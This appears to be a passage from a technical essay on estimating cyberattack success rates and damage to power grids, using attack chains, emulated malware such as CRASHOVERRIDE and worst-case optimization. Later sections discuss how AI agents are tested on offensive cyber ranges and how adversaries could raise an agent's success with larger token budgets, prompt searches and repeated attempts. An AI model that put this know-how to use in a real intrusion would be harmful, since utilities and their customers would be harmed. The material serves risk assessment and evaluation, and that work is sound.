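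| Scan | Fast | 30 seconds | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Scan | Slow | 61 seconds | 0.70 | 0.30 |

An attacker who uses the fast scan gets through both steps with probability 0.435 × 0.31, or 0.135. If Snort is dropping packets during the first step, the probability is 0.628 × 0.31, or 0.195. The slow scan takes twice as long and does not improve the attacker's chance of success.

The experts had assumed that the defender would detect the malware's command-and-control message 5 percent of the time, but the rate measured in the emulation was 56.5 percent. Using the measured values for both steps in the first version of the chain lowers the success rate of the whole attack from 3.9 percent to 1.4 percent, or to 2.1 percent if Snort is dropping packets. With MITRE's values for the other steps and the most skilled defender, the first attack variant succeeds in 4.3 percent of attempts and the second in 1.5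 percent.

The team combined its measurements with MITRE's data in a similar way and plotted how long the attacker takes to become ready against the share of time the attacker then stays ready. An overloaded Snort sped the attacker up, and having to find more than one field device slowed the attacker down. These expected results would probably hold even if every probability were somewhat wrong, but the absolute success rates would not.

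### How far off the product could be

Neither the final report nor Outkin and colleagues give intervals for these probabilities. To see how wide they might be, assume that each came from 100 runs. The standard error of a rate p from n runs is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.050 for 0.435 and 0.046 for 0.31. Relative to the rates themselves, these are errors of 11 and 15 percent. The relative error of a product of independent estimates is the square root of the sum of the squares:

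√(0.114² + 0.149²) = 0.188

The standard error of the product is therefore 0.135 × 0.188, or 0.025, and the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.18. An analyst who ran the two steps together would need about 180 runs for the same precision.

The saving is larger for a long chain. With 100 runs for each of the seven uncertain steps in the hourly chain, the 95 percent interval for the chain's 3.9 percent success rate would be about 2.5 to 6.2 percent. It would take about 440 whole attacks to match that precision, because most of them end early and provide no data on the later steps.

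Each step adds (1 − p)/p divided by its number of runs to the squared relative error, so the steps that attackers rarely pass contribute most of it. The employee's decision to follow the link accounts for 53 percent of the total, and the scan for 28 percent. Extra runs would help most on the link step, but an emulator has no real employees, so the analyst has to rely on field studies for that step.

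For the measured steps, the choice of alert threshold may cause more error than chance does. Calculating a probability of detection requires a threshold number of alerts, which the command-and-control study did not define. If Snort raised ten alerts in 16 seconds on average, with the usual random variation, the attacker would go undetected 22 percent of the time with a threshold of eight alerts and 70 percent of the time with a threshold of twelve. With the fast scan, the product would be between 0.07 and 0.22, a wider range than the sampling error gives.

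The 16-second duration matters even more, because the malware in a real intrusion would have to stay in contact with its server for much longer. If every 16 seconds carried the same independent chance of detection, the attacker's chance of going unnoticed would drop from the published 0.435 for 16 seconds to 0.04 for a full minute.

### Detection in the last state

Midway through the project, before it had much experimental data, the team used the chain to find where better detection would help most. Its measure was the share of time the attacker spends in the ready state, able to damage the grid at will. Pinar and colleagues found that raising the hourly probability of detection in that state from 0.005 to 0.01 greatly reduced this share, and that a similar improvement in any other state did much less. They concluded that a defender would get the most for its money by looking for malware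 in the control network.

An attacker who stays ready for an average of S hours and takes T hours to become ready is ready for S/(S + T) of the time. If the chance of losing readiness is 0.005 an hour, S is 200 hours, and if it is 0.01, S is 100 hours. With the other values from the hourly chain, T is 100 hours.

| Defender | Success per attempt | Average time to become ready | Share of time ready |
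|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-state detection at 0.005 an hour | 3.9 percent | 100 hours | 67 percent |
| Ready-state detection at 0.01 an hour | 3.9 percent | 100 hours | 50 percent |
| Ready-state detection at 0.005, detection of running malware raised from 0.25 to 0.50 | 2.6 percent | 143 hours | 58 percent |

Better detection in the ready state helps only against an attacker who waits, for example to strike several companies at once or to hold the access in reserve. It has no effect on the first two columns of results. Pinar and colleagues report in the handbook that the malware in SECURE's power grid experiments ran for just two minutes. A defender who detects one intruder in a hundred each hour would almost never stop an attacker who strikes immediately. Against that attacker, the improvement in the third row is the one that helps.

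Outkin and colleagues agree that detection in the ready state gives the best return, but warn that a defender who relies on it alone has no other protection if it fails. They also found that making any single step hard has little effect on the share of time spent in the ready state, since an attacker who can keep trying will eventually get past that step.

The inputs for the ready state are also the weakest in the chain. The final report starts from 0.005 per hour and Outkin and colleagues use 0.05, so the average stay is either 200 hours or 20. MITRE's data give values from 0 to 0.67 per step, depending on the defender and the attack variant, and the steps have no fixed length. The analysis also leaves out costs. It compares equal increases in probability, but a company might pay far more for one than for another.

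### Alerts, staff and repeated attempts

In the chain, every alert counts as a detection and every detection as an eviction, with no security staff in between. If staff acted in time on half of the alerts, the attacker would get through command and control with probability 1 − 0.565/2 and through the scan with probability 1 − 0.69/2. The product would be 0.47 instead of 0.135.

Eviction may also be incomplete. Outkin and colleagues send the attacker back to the first state after any detection, although they note that a defender might find the malware used for one move and miss the rest. They say that a chain in which detection sends the attacker only part of the way back would work the same way but would need much more data. An attacker who keeps a foothold after detection starts the next attempt from state 4 or 5 and skips the step that fails most often.

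Another assumption is that success and detection are independent within a step. The scan finishes with probability 0.64 and the defender detects it with probability 0.50, so the probability of success without detection would be 0.32. But success and detection both depend on the order in which Nmap probes the hosts. If it reaches the open hosts first, the attacker succeeds early and has triggered few resets. Without independence, the probability of success without detection could be anywhere from 0.14, if every detected scan succeeds, to 0.50, if every undetected scan does.

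The estimate also treats repeated attempts as independent. At 3.9 percent each, 25 attempts give the attacker a 63 percent chance of becoming ready at least once. That chance is too high if the 3.9 percent is an average over very different companies. If one company in ten is badly protected, with a 39 percent chance per attempt, and the rest are safe, the attacker becomes ready at about 10 percent of companies after 25 attempts on each.

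A real defender also learns from earlier detections. Outkin and colleagues mention one who counts detections and rebuilds the system when the count reaches a limit. The attacker can't see the count, so the odds change for reasons the chain doesn't show. An analyst can fix this by adding states, such as "scanning, with two earlier detections", but each addition multiplies the number of probabilities to estimate.

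### When multiplying gives the wrong answer

A product of step rates is exact if the analyst measures each rate under the conditions in which the attacker really arrives at the step. In separate tests of the steps, each one usually begins from a standard starting point, and the results are averages over whatever varies. For two steps with rates p and q that vary from case to case,

average of (p × q) = (average of p) × (average of q) + covariance of p and q

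If the cases that favor the attacker at one step also favor the attacker at the other, the covariance is positive and the product of the averages is too low. A negative covariance makes the product too high.

In MITRE's data on the second attack variant, nine of the twelve vendors detected the malware running and six detected the next step. Multiplying the shares of vendors that missed each step gives 3/12 × 6/12, or 12.5 percent. But the attacker would get past both steps at 25 percent of companies if the three vendors that missed the first step also missed the second, and at none if all three caught it. MITRE released the results, so an analyst can count the vendors that missed both steps instead of multiplying.

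The next table works through four other cases. The rates are invented, but each case could easily occur in a test of an intruder.

| Case | Product of step rates | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the networks are old, with a rate of 0.8 at each of four steps, and half are well maintained, with a rate of 0.2 | 6 percent | 21 percent |
| The steps measured form one route (13.5 percent), and a second, independent route works 10 percent of the time | 13.5 percent | 22 percent |
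| Half of the attempts are noisy, with rates of 0.9 and 0.1 at two steps, and half are quiet, with rates of 0.3 and 0.7 | 24 percent | 15 percent |
| Both steps work 60 percent of the time with a full time budget, but the second works only 30 percent of the time with what the first leaves over | 36 percent | 18 percent |

The first two cases probably matter most for estimates that cover many networks, because a company with weak passwords is likely to have unpatched computers as well. The last two can make the product too high even on a single network.

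A modest number of complete attacks can show whether the product of the step probabilities is badly wrong. If the product is 13.5 percent but 14 of 40 complete attacks succeed, the 95 percent interval is 21 to 52 percent, so the product is too low. Forty attacks are too few to confirm the product to within a few percentage points, but they can reveal a large error, such as one caused by a route left out of the chain. SECURE did not run its nine states as one emulated attack, so its product has not been checked this way.

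### Scoring an AI agent step by step

On AISI's range "The Last Ones", Claude Opus 4.6 never finished, but it completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps.

Agents that average 16 steps can have very different success rates. An agent that always gets stuck after step 16 would never succeed. One that completes every step in half of its attempts and none in the other half would succeed 50 percent of the time. An agent that has the same probability of completing each step, and stops at its first failure, would need a probability of about 0.953 to average 16 steps, and would complete the whole intrusion 22 percent of the time. That agent would fail ten times in a row about 9 percent of the time, so Opus 4.6's ten failures are weak evidence that it got stuck at particular steps.

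Testers learn more from the number of attempts that reach each stage. In a hypothetical test of ten attempts, nine get a first foothold, eight go on to steal a password, five of those reach the last subnet, and none gets into the database. The database is the obstacle, but only five attempts tested it. Five failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 45 percent at that stage. Since half the attempts got that far, the limit for the whole attack is roughly half of that, or 23 percent. The overall result of 0 in 10 gives a limit of 26 percent, so scoring the steps hardly lowers it.

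The scores are more useful for deciding where to start the next runs. The testers can save the state of the range and the agent's notes from the five attempts that reached the last subnet, then continue eight times from each. If all 40 continuations fail, the limit for the last stage drops to about 7 percent, and the limit for the whole attack drops to about 4 percent if half of all attempts really get that far. If four succeed, the estimate for the whole attack is 0.5 × 0.1, or 5 percent. At that rate, ten complete attempts would all fail 60 percent of the time. If the last stage takes a quarter of an attempt's tokens, the 40 continuations use as many tokens as ten complete attempts.

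Several details can spoil this estimate:

- The continuations have to start from states that the agent reached itself. A tidy starting point written by the testers, with all the right passwords in one file, makes the last stage too easy. It could also make it too hard, if the agent would have picked up something useful on the way.
- Each continuation should get only the tokens that were left when the original attempt reached that point.
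- Every attempt that reached the stage needs the same number of continuations. If the testers continue only the promising ones, the success rate will be too high.
- Forty continuations from five starting points are less informative than 40 from 40, since a bad early decision affects all eight runs that inherit it. The true limits are therefore somewhat higher than 7 and 4 percent.

If an agent runs out of tokens while still making progress on a step, counting the attempt as a failure makes the step look harder than it is. The testers can report pass rates for a given token budget, or extend a few of these attempts to see whether the agent completes the step.

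The step list also describes only the route the designers had in mind. An agent that finds a shortcut may skip ten steps, reach the database, and still score lower than one that gets stuck just before the end. Multiplying pass rates would count the skipped steps as failures, so testers should always also record whether the agent reached the goal.

### From benchmark scores to annual damage

Other researchers get their step probabilities from experts instead of a range. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of different kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, part of a project led by the AI risk organization SaferAI. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. Like SECURE's chain, the models take their steps from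 MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue.

The researchers first used threat reports, past cases and a review by one expert per model to estimate each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI. Then they asked how the factors would change for an attacker whose AI system achieves a given score on two benchmarks. The benchmarks were Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws that earned their finders a reward. For one of the nine models, nine security experts gave estimates in two rounds with a discussion in between, a procedure called a Delphi study. For the other eight, language models gave the estimates instead, and one human expert checked them for implausible values.

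The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. The companion paper *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes fitting a distribution to each estimate and drawing samples to get a distribution for the total risk. Murray and colleagues draw all of the factors from one expert at a time and then pool the results, which preserves the disagreement between experts. If one expert gives 0.2 for each of three steps and another gives 0.8, multiplying each expert's estimates gives 0.008 and 0.512, which average 0.26. Averaging the experts at each step first would give 0.5³, or 0.125.

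AI systems at the level available during the study raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine models. The risk was significantly higher again for a hypothetical system that can reliably solve every task in both benchmarks. Of the 14 stages of attack in the ATT&CK catalogue, AI helped most with getting in, running malicious code and causing the final damage. No single factor drove the increase. Because the four factors multiply, an AI system that raised each by half would increase the expected damage about fivefold.

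Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now. Their experts differed greatly in confidence, and the estimates spread further apart for harder benchmark tasks. The language models gave lower and more confident estimates than the humans, especially for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. Nobody has checked either group's estimates against real attacks, so the models' confidence is not evidence of accuracy.

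A benchmark score is also further from a real intrusion than the number of steps completed on a range. It measures whether an AI system can solve separate tasks, and the experts have to guess how that carries over to a chain of steps on a live network. Results from ranges could replace some of these guesses, just as SECURE's emulations replaced two of the experts' values and changed one by a factor of eleven.

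More precise success rates would improve only part of the risk estimate. The human experts disagreed far more about the quantities than about the probabilities. If the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage are each uncertain by a factor of 5 either way, and the success rate by a factor of 1.4, the risk estimate is uncertain by a factor of about 17. Knowing the success rate exactly would reduce that to about 16.

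## Average attacks and worst-case attacks

Suppose a utility has ten substations. Losing any of the first nine would cut off 10 megawatts of demand, and losing the tenth would cut off 300. An analyst who emulates 1,000 attacks on substations picked at random will find an average loss of about 39 megawatts, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 34 to 44. The interval is correct, and more runs would narrow it, but an attacker who has seen a map of the grid will attack the tenth substation and cut off 300 megawatts.

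A confidence interval accounts for random variation among runs drawn from a distribution that the analyst chose. Attackers choose their own settings, looking for those that do the most harm or leave the fewest traces. SECURE's optimization team therefore calculated the worst that an attacker with given resources could do.

### Random attacks on a 118-bus grid

The team started from the existing N-k model, in which a grid has N components and an attacker can disable k of them. The attacker picks the components whose loss leaves the most demand unserved even after the grid operator adjusts the remaining generators. This is a bilevel problem, with the operator's optimization nested inside the attacker's. The model doesn't specify how the attacker disables the components, so the result applies to both malware and explosives.

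Pinar and colleagues ran it on the IEEE 118-bus system, a standard test grid. A bus is a point where lines, generators and customers connect, and an attack on a bus disabled everything connected to it. The team compared 1,000 random attacks with the worst attack the model could find, for different numbers of attacked buses. The worst attack could be much more severe than even the most severe random ones.

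A larger random sample would hardly have helped find the worst combination. There are about 175 million ways to choose five buses out of 118, so 1,000 random draws have roughly a 1 in 175,000 chance of including it. The same draws would still give a good estimate of the average loss and of the 95th percentile.

### Designing a network for the worst attack

A trilevel problem adds a defender who moves first. Arguello, Johnson and Gearhart (2021), in *A Trilevel Model for Segmentation of the Power Transmission Grid Cyber Network*, used one to divide a grid's control network into segments, so that an intruder in one segment can't easily reach the others. The designer picks the segments that make the worst attack as mild as possible:

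min (designs) max (attacks) min (operator's responses) of the lost load

In their network, the attacker first has to break into a balancing authority, which manages the flow of power among utilities, then a control centre, and then substations. Entering a segment uses up one unit of the attacker's budget. Once inside a substation's segment, the attacker switches off all the equipment it controls.

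Their first test grid has nine buses and 315 megawatts of demand. An attacker with a budget of five can black out the whole grid by entering the balancing authority, one control centre and the three substations that serve all the customers. The table gives the worst-case loss for several designs.

| Extra segments | Worst-case loss (megawatts) |
|---|---|
| None | 315 |
| One at each of the three levels | 315 |
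| Two in the control centres | 225 |
| Two in the balancing authority | 190 |

Three extra segments, one at each level, made no difference, while two in the balancing authority reduced the loss by 40 percent.

On a 30-bus grid, an attacker with a budget of six could cut off 119 megawatts, or 63 percent of demand. Four extra segments reduced that to 53 megawatts. One of the four was in a second balancing authority, which the original worst attack did not touch. A designer who defended only against that attack would have left this segment out, and the attacker could then have switched to the low-voltage part of the grid and still cut off 105 megawatts.

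### CRASHOVERRIDE on part of the Texas grid

These results come from equations. *Cyber-Physical Emulation and Optimization of Worst-Case Cyber Attacks on the Power Grid* (Castillo, Arguello and colleagues, 2019) reported a first attempt to combine worst-case calculations with emulated malware. The SECURE team later combined the two on part of the synthetic 2,000-bus Texas grid.

The team ran the CRASHOVERRIDE malware 800 times against sets of field devices drawn from a group of 49. They varied which devices it attacked, whether it switched equipment once or repeatedly, and the time between switches. They also turned off the relays' protective functions to make the effects easier to see, so the losses may not match those on a protected grid.

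Losses generally rose with the number of devices attacked, but varied enormously for a given number. With four devices, the result depended heavily on which four they were. The average was therefore a poor guide to any single attack, and the team also fitted a line to the 95th percentile, the loss that one random attack in 20 exceeds. On the team's normalized scale, the result was

95th percentile of lost load = 440.18 + 27.10 × number of devices

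The line gives a loss of 549 when the malware attacks four devices and 657 when it attacks eight, so doubling the number of devices raises the loss by only 20 percent. It also gives a loss of 440 when the malware attacks no devices, so it can't be right for the smallest attacks.

Pinar and colleagues suggest using this formula instead of the worst case in studies of the whole attack. That makes sense for an attacker who hits whatever vulnerable devices a scan finds, but an attacker who knows the grid can choose devices that cause more damage. There are 211,876 ways to choose four devices out of 49, and if the random runs drew each combination with equal probability, about 10,600 of them exceed the 95th percentile.

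In a second study, the optimization team calculated the worst attack on the original network and on an optimally segmented one. The emulation team then ran CRASHOVERRIDE against each set of targets with 100 combinations of its other settings. The segmented network clearly lost less load. However, the team did not build the new segments in the emulator and only changed the list of devices that the malware attacked. The runs therefore measure the damage from attacking a restricted list of targets, but do not test whether the new segments would stop an intruder from reaching other devices. The team also did not determine whether the optimized design was better than one an expert would draw up.

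### Sensors and the attacker's detour

A defender can also use optimization to decide where to put intrusion detectors. Suppose an attacker has two routes, with a 72 percent chance of going undetected on the first and 60 percent on the second. A sensor on the first route cuts the chance there to 30 percent. The average chance of evasion across the two routes falls from 66 to 45 percent, but for an attacker who always takes the better route, it falls only from 72 to 60 percent.

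SECURE's sensor-placement model accounts for this detour. In an example on a nine-bus grid, the attacker wanted to cut off at least 125 megawatts, about 40 percent of demand, and could do so undetected about 72 percent of the time. With seven new sensors in the best positions, the attacker's best remaining option was to attack a single controller, passing two of the new sensors on the way. That attack had a 24 percent chance of going undetected.

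The detection probabilities in this example are hypothetical, so the fall from 72 to 24 percent illustrates the method but doesn't predict how well real sensors would perform. The team also developed a robust version of the model, which chooses sensor positions that still work if some sensors fail or perform worse than advertised.

### What the worst case assumes

An optimizer can prove that no attack in its model does more damage than the one it found, but real attacks may do more or less damage than the model predicts.

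- **Power flow.** The grid models use a simplified set of equations, called DC power flow, that approximates how alternating current behaves. Even so, they are hard to solve for large attack budgets on grids with a few hundred buses. One way to speed them up is to drop Ohm's law, which lets the operator in the model route power more freely than physics allows and so understates the damage.
- **Attack budget.** The analyst has to say in advance how many components or segments the attacker can reach. Johnson and Dey (2021), in *A Scalable Lower Bound for the Worst-Case Relay Attack Problem*, point out that small budgets are realistic for physical attacks, but that cyber attackers need no physical resources and could hit large parts of a grid. Arguello and colleagues suggest setting the budget by how many segments an intruder could enter before a detector raises an alert. They left this for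 future work.
- **Knowledge.** The attacker knows the whole system, including where the defender has put the sensors. This overstates what most intruders can do.
- **Techniques.** The sensor model limits each hacking group to techniques it has already used, because learning new ones takes time. An AI agent could shorten that time considerably.

### A tester's agent and an adversary's

A success rate for an AI agent is also an average over runs with settings the testers chose. Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 on "The Last Ones" apply to AISI's prompts, tools and limit of 100 million tokens. An adversary can change all of these and keep whatever works best. If five versions of an agent have true success rates of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent, a tester who averages them will report 30 percent, but an adversary who finds the best version will succeed half the time. The adversary can search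 for that version on a private copy of the target, where failures do no harm.

Researchers call this search for a model's best performance "elicitation." The evidence is clearest for token budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reported tests, run with Irregular, that gave models far larger budgets than usual. Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Runs at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average, so the expense would hardly restrain an adversary.

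AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the leading models' time horizon at 80 percent reliability from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task in the suite AISI described in May 2026 takes 12 hours. No model finished "The Last Ones" with a limit below 30 million tokens.

The token budgets in these tests were often too small to show the models' limits. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, all ten models tested on AISI's shorter cyber tasks were still improving at the 50-million-token limit, as were three of the five models tested on "The Last Ones" at 100 million.

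*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that agents succeeded more often on the offensive benchmark Cybench when they used more tokens, though the gains were uneven. Using more tokens brought no meaningful gain on a defensive benchmark, where agents investigate an attack from its records. If this pattern holds more widely, larger token budgets will favour attackers.

Many tests still use a single tight limit. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes a benchmark of 1,148 generated cyber ranges, on which each agent gets 300 turns and one hour, with one run for each combination of range and test condition. The variety of networks is useful for estimating an average. But one agent with a lower success rate also stopped earlier and explored less on difficult attacks, and an adversary might achieve more with it by making it continue.

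There is less evidence on prompts and tools. AISI says it could not separate the effect of the agent software from that of the model in its tests with Irregular. A tester also cannot calculate an agent's worst case as SECURE did for a grid, because no equations describe how the agent responds to a prompt. A tester who tries 20 prompts learns only which of those 20 works best. The best possible prompt may do much better, just as the worst attack on the 118-bus grid did much more damage than 1,000 random ones.

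### Five attempts instead of one

An adversary can also keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a success rate of 30 percent, an adversary who makes five attempts has an 83 percent chance of at least one success. But if the 30 percent comes from 3 successes in 10, the interval for the success rate is 7 to 65 percent, so the chance of at least one success in five attempts could be anywhere from 29 percent to over 99 percent. An adversary who wants a 95 percent chance of getting in would need between 3 and 44 attempts.

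Attempts on a range are independent if the testers restore it to its starting state each time. On a defended network, each attempt changes the conditions for the next. A failed attempt may alert the staff, who then change a stolen password or close the hole the attacker used. If half of all failed attempts lead the staff to shut the attacker out for good, the chance of at least one success in five attempts falls from 83 to 46 percent. The attacker learns too, and may return with a map of the network and a list of passwords that still work. If nobody reacts and each failure adds 10 points to the success rate of the next attempt, the chance rises from 83 to 97 percent.

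The outcomes of attempts on the same network are also linked, as in the example of the one badly protected company in ten. If success rates average 30 percent across networks with a standard deviation of 25 points, and follow a beta distribution (a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1), at least one of five attempts on the same network succeeds about 64 percent of the time on average.

This also affects how an adversary should divide a fixed number of tokens. In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million. The tokens for one long attempt are enough for 25 short ones, which would have a 72 percent chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent. But if the 5 percent means that short attempts always work on one network in 20 and never on the others, all 25 together would still succeed only 5 percent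 of the time. On "The Last Ones", splitting 100 million tokens into five attempts would give each one 20 million, fewer than any model has needed to finish. Making 25 short attempts on a defended network also gives the staff 25 chances to notice the intruder.
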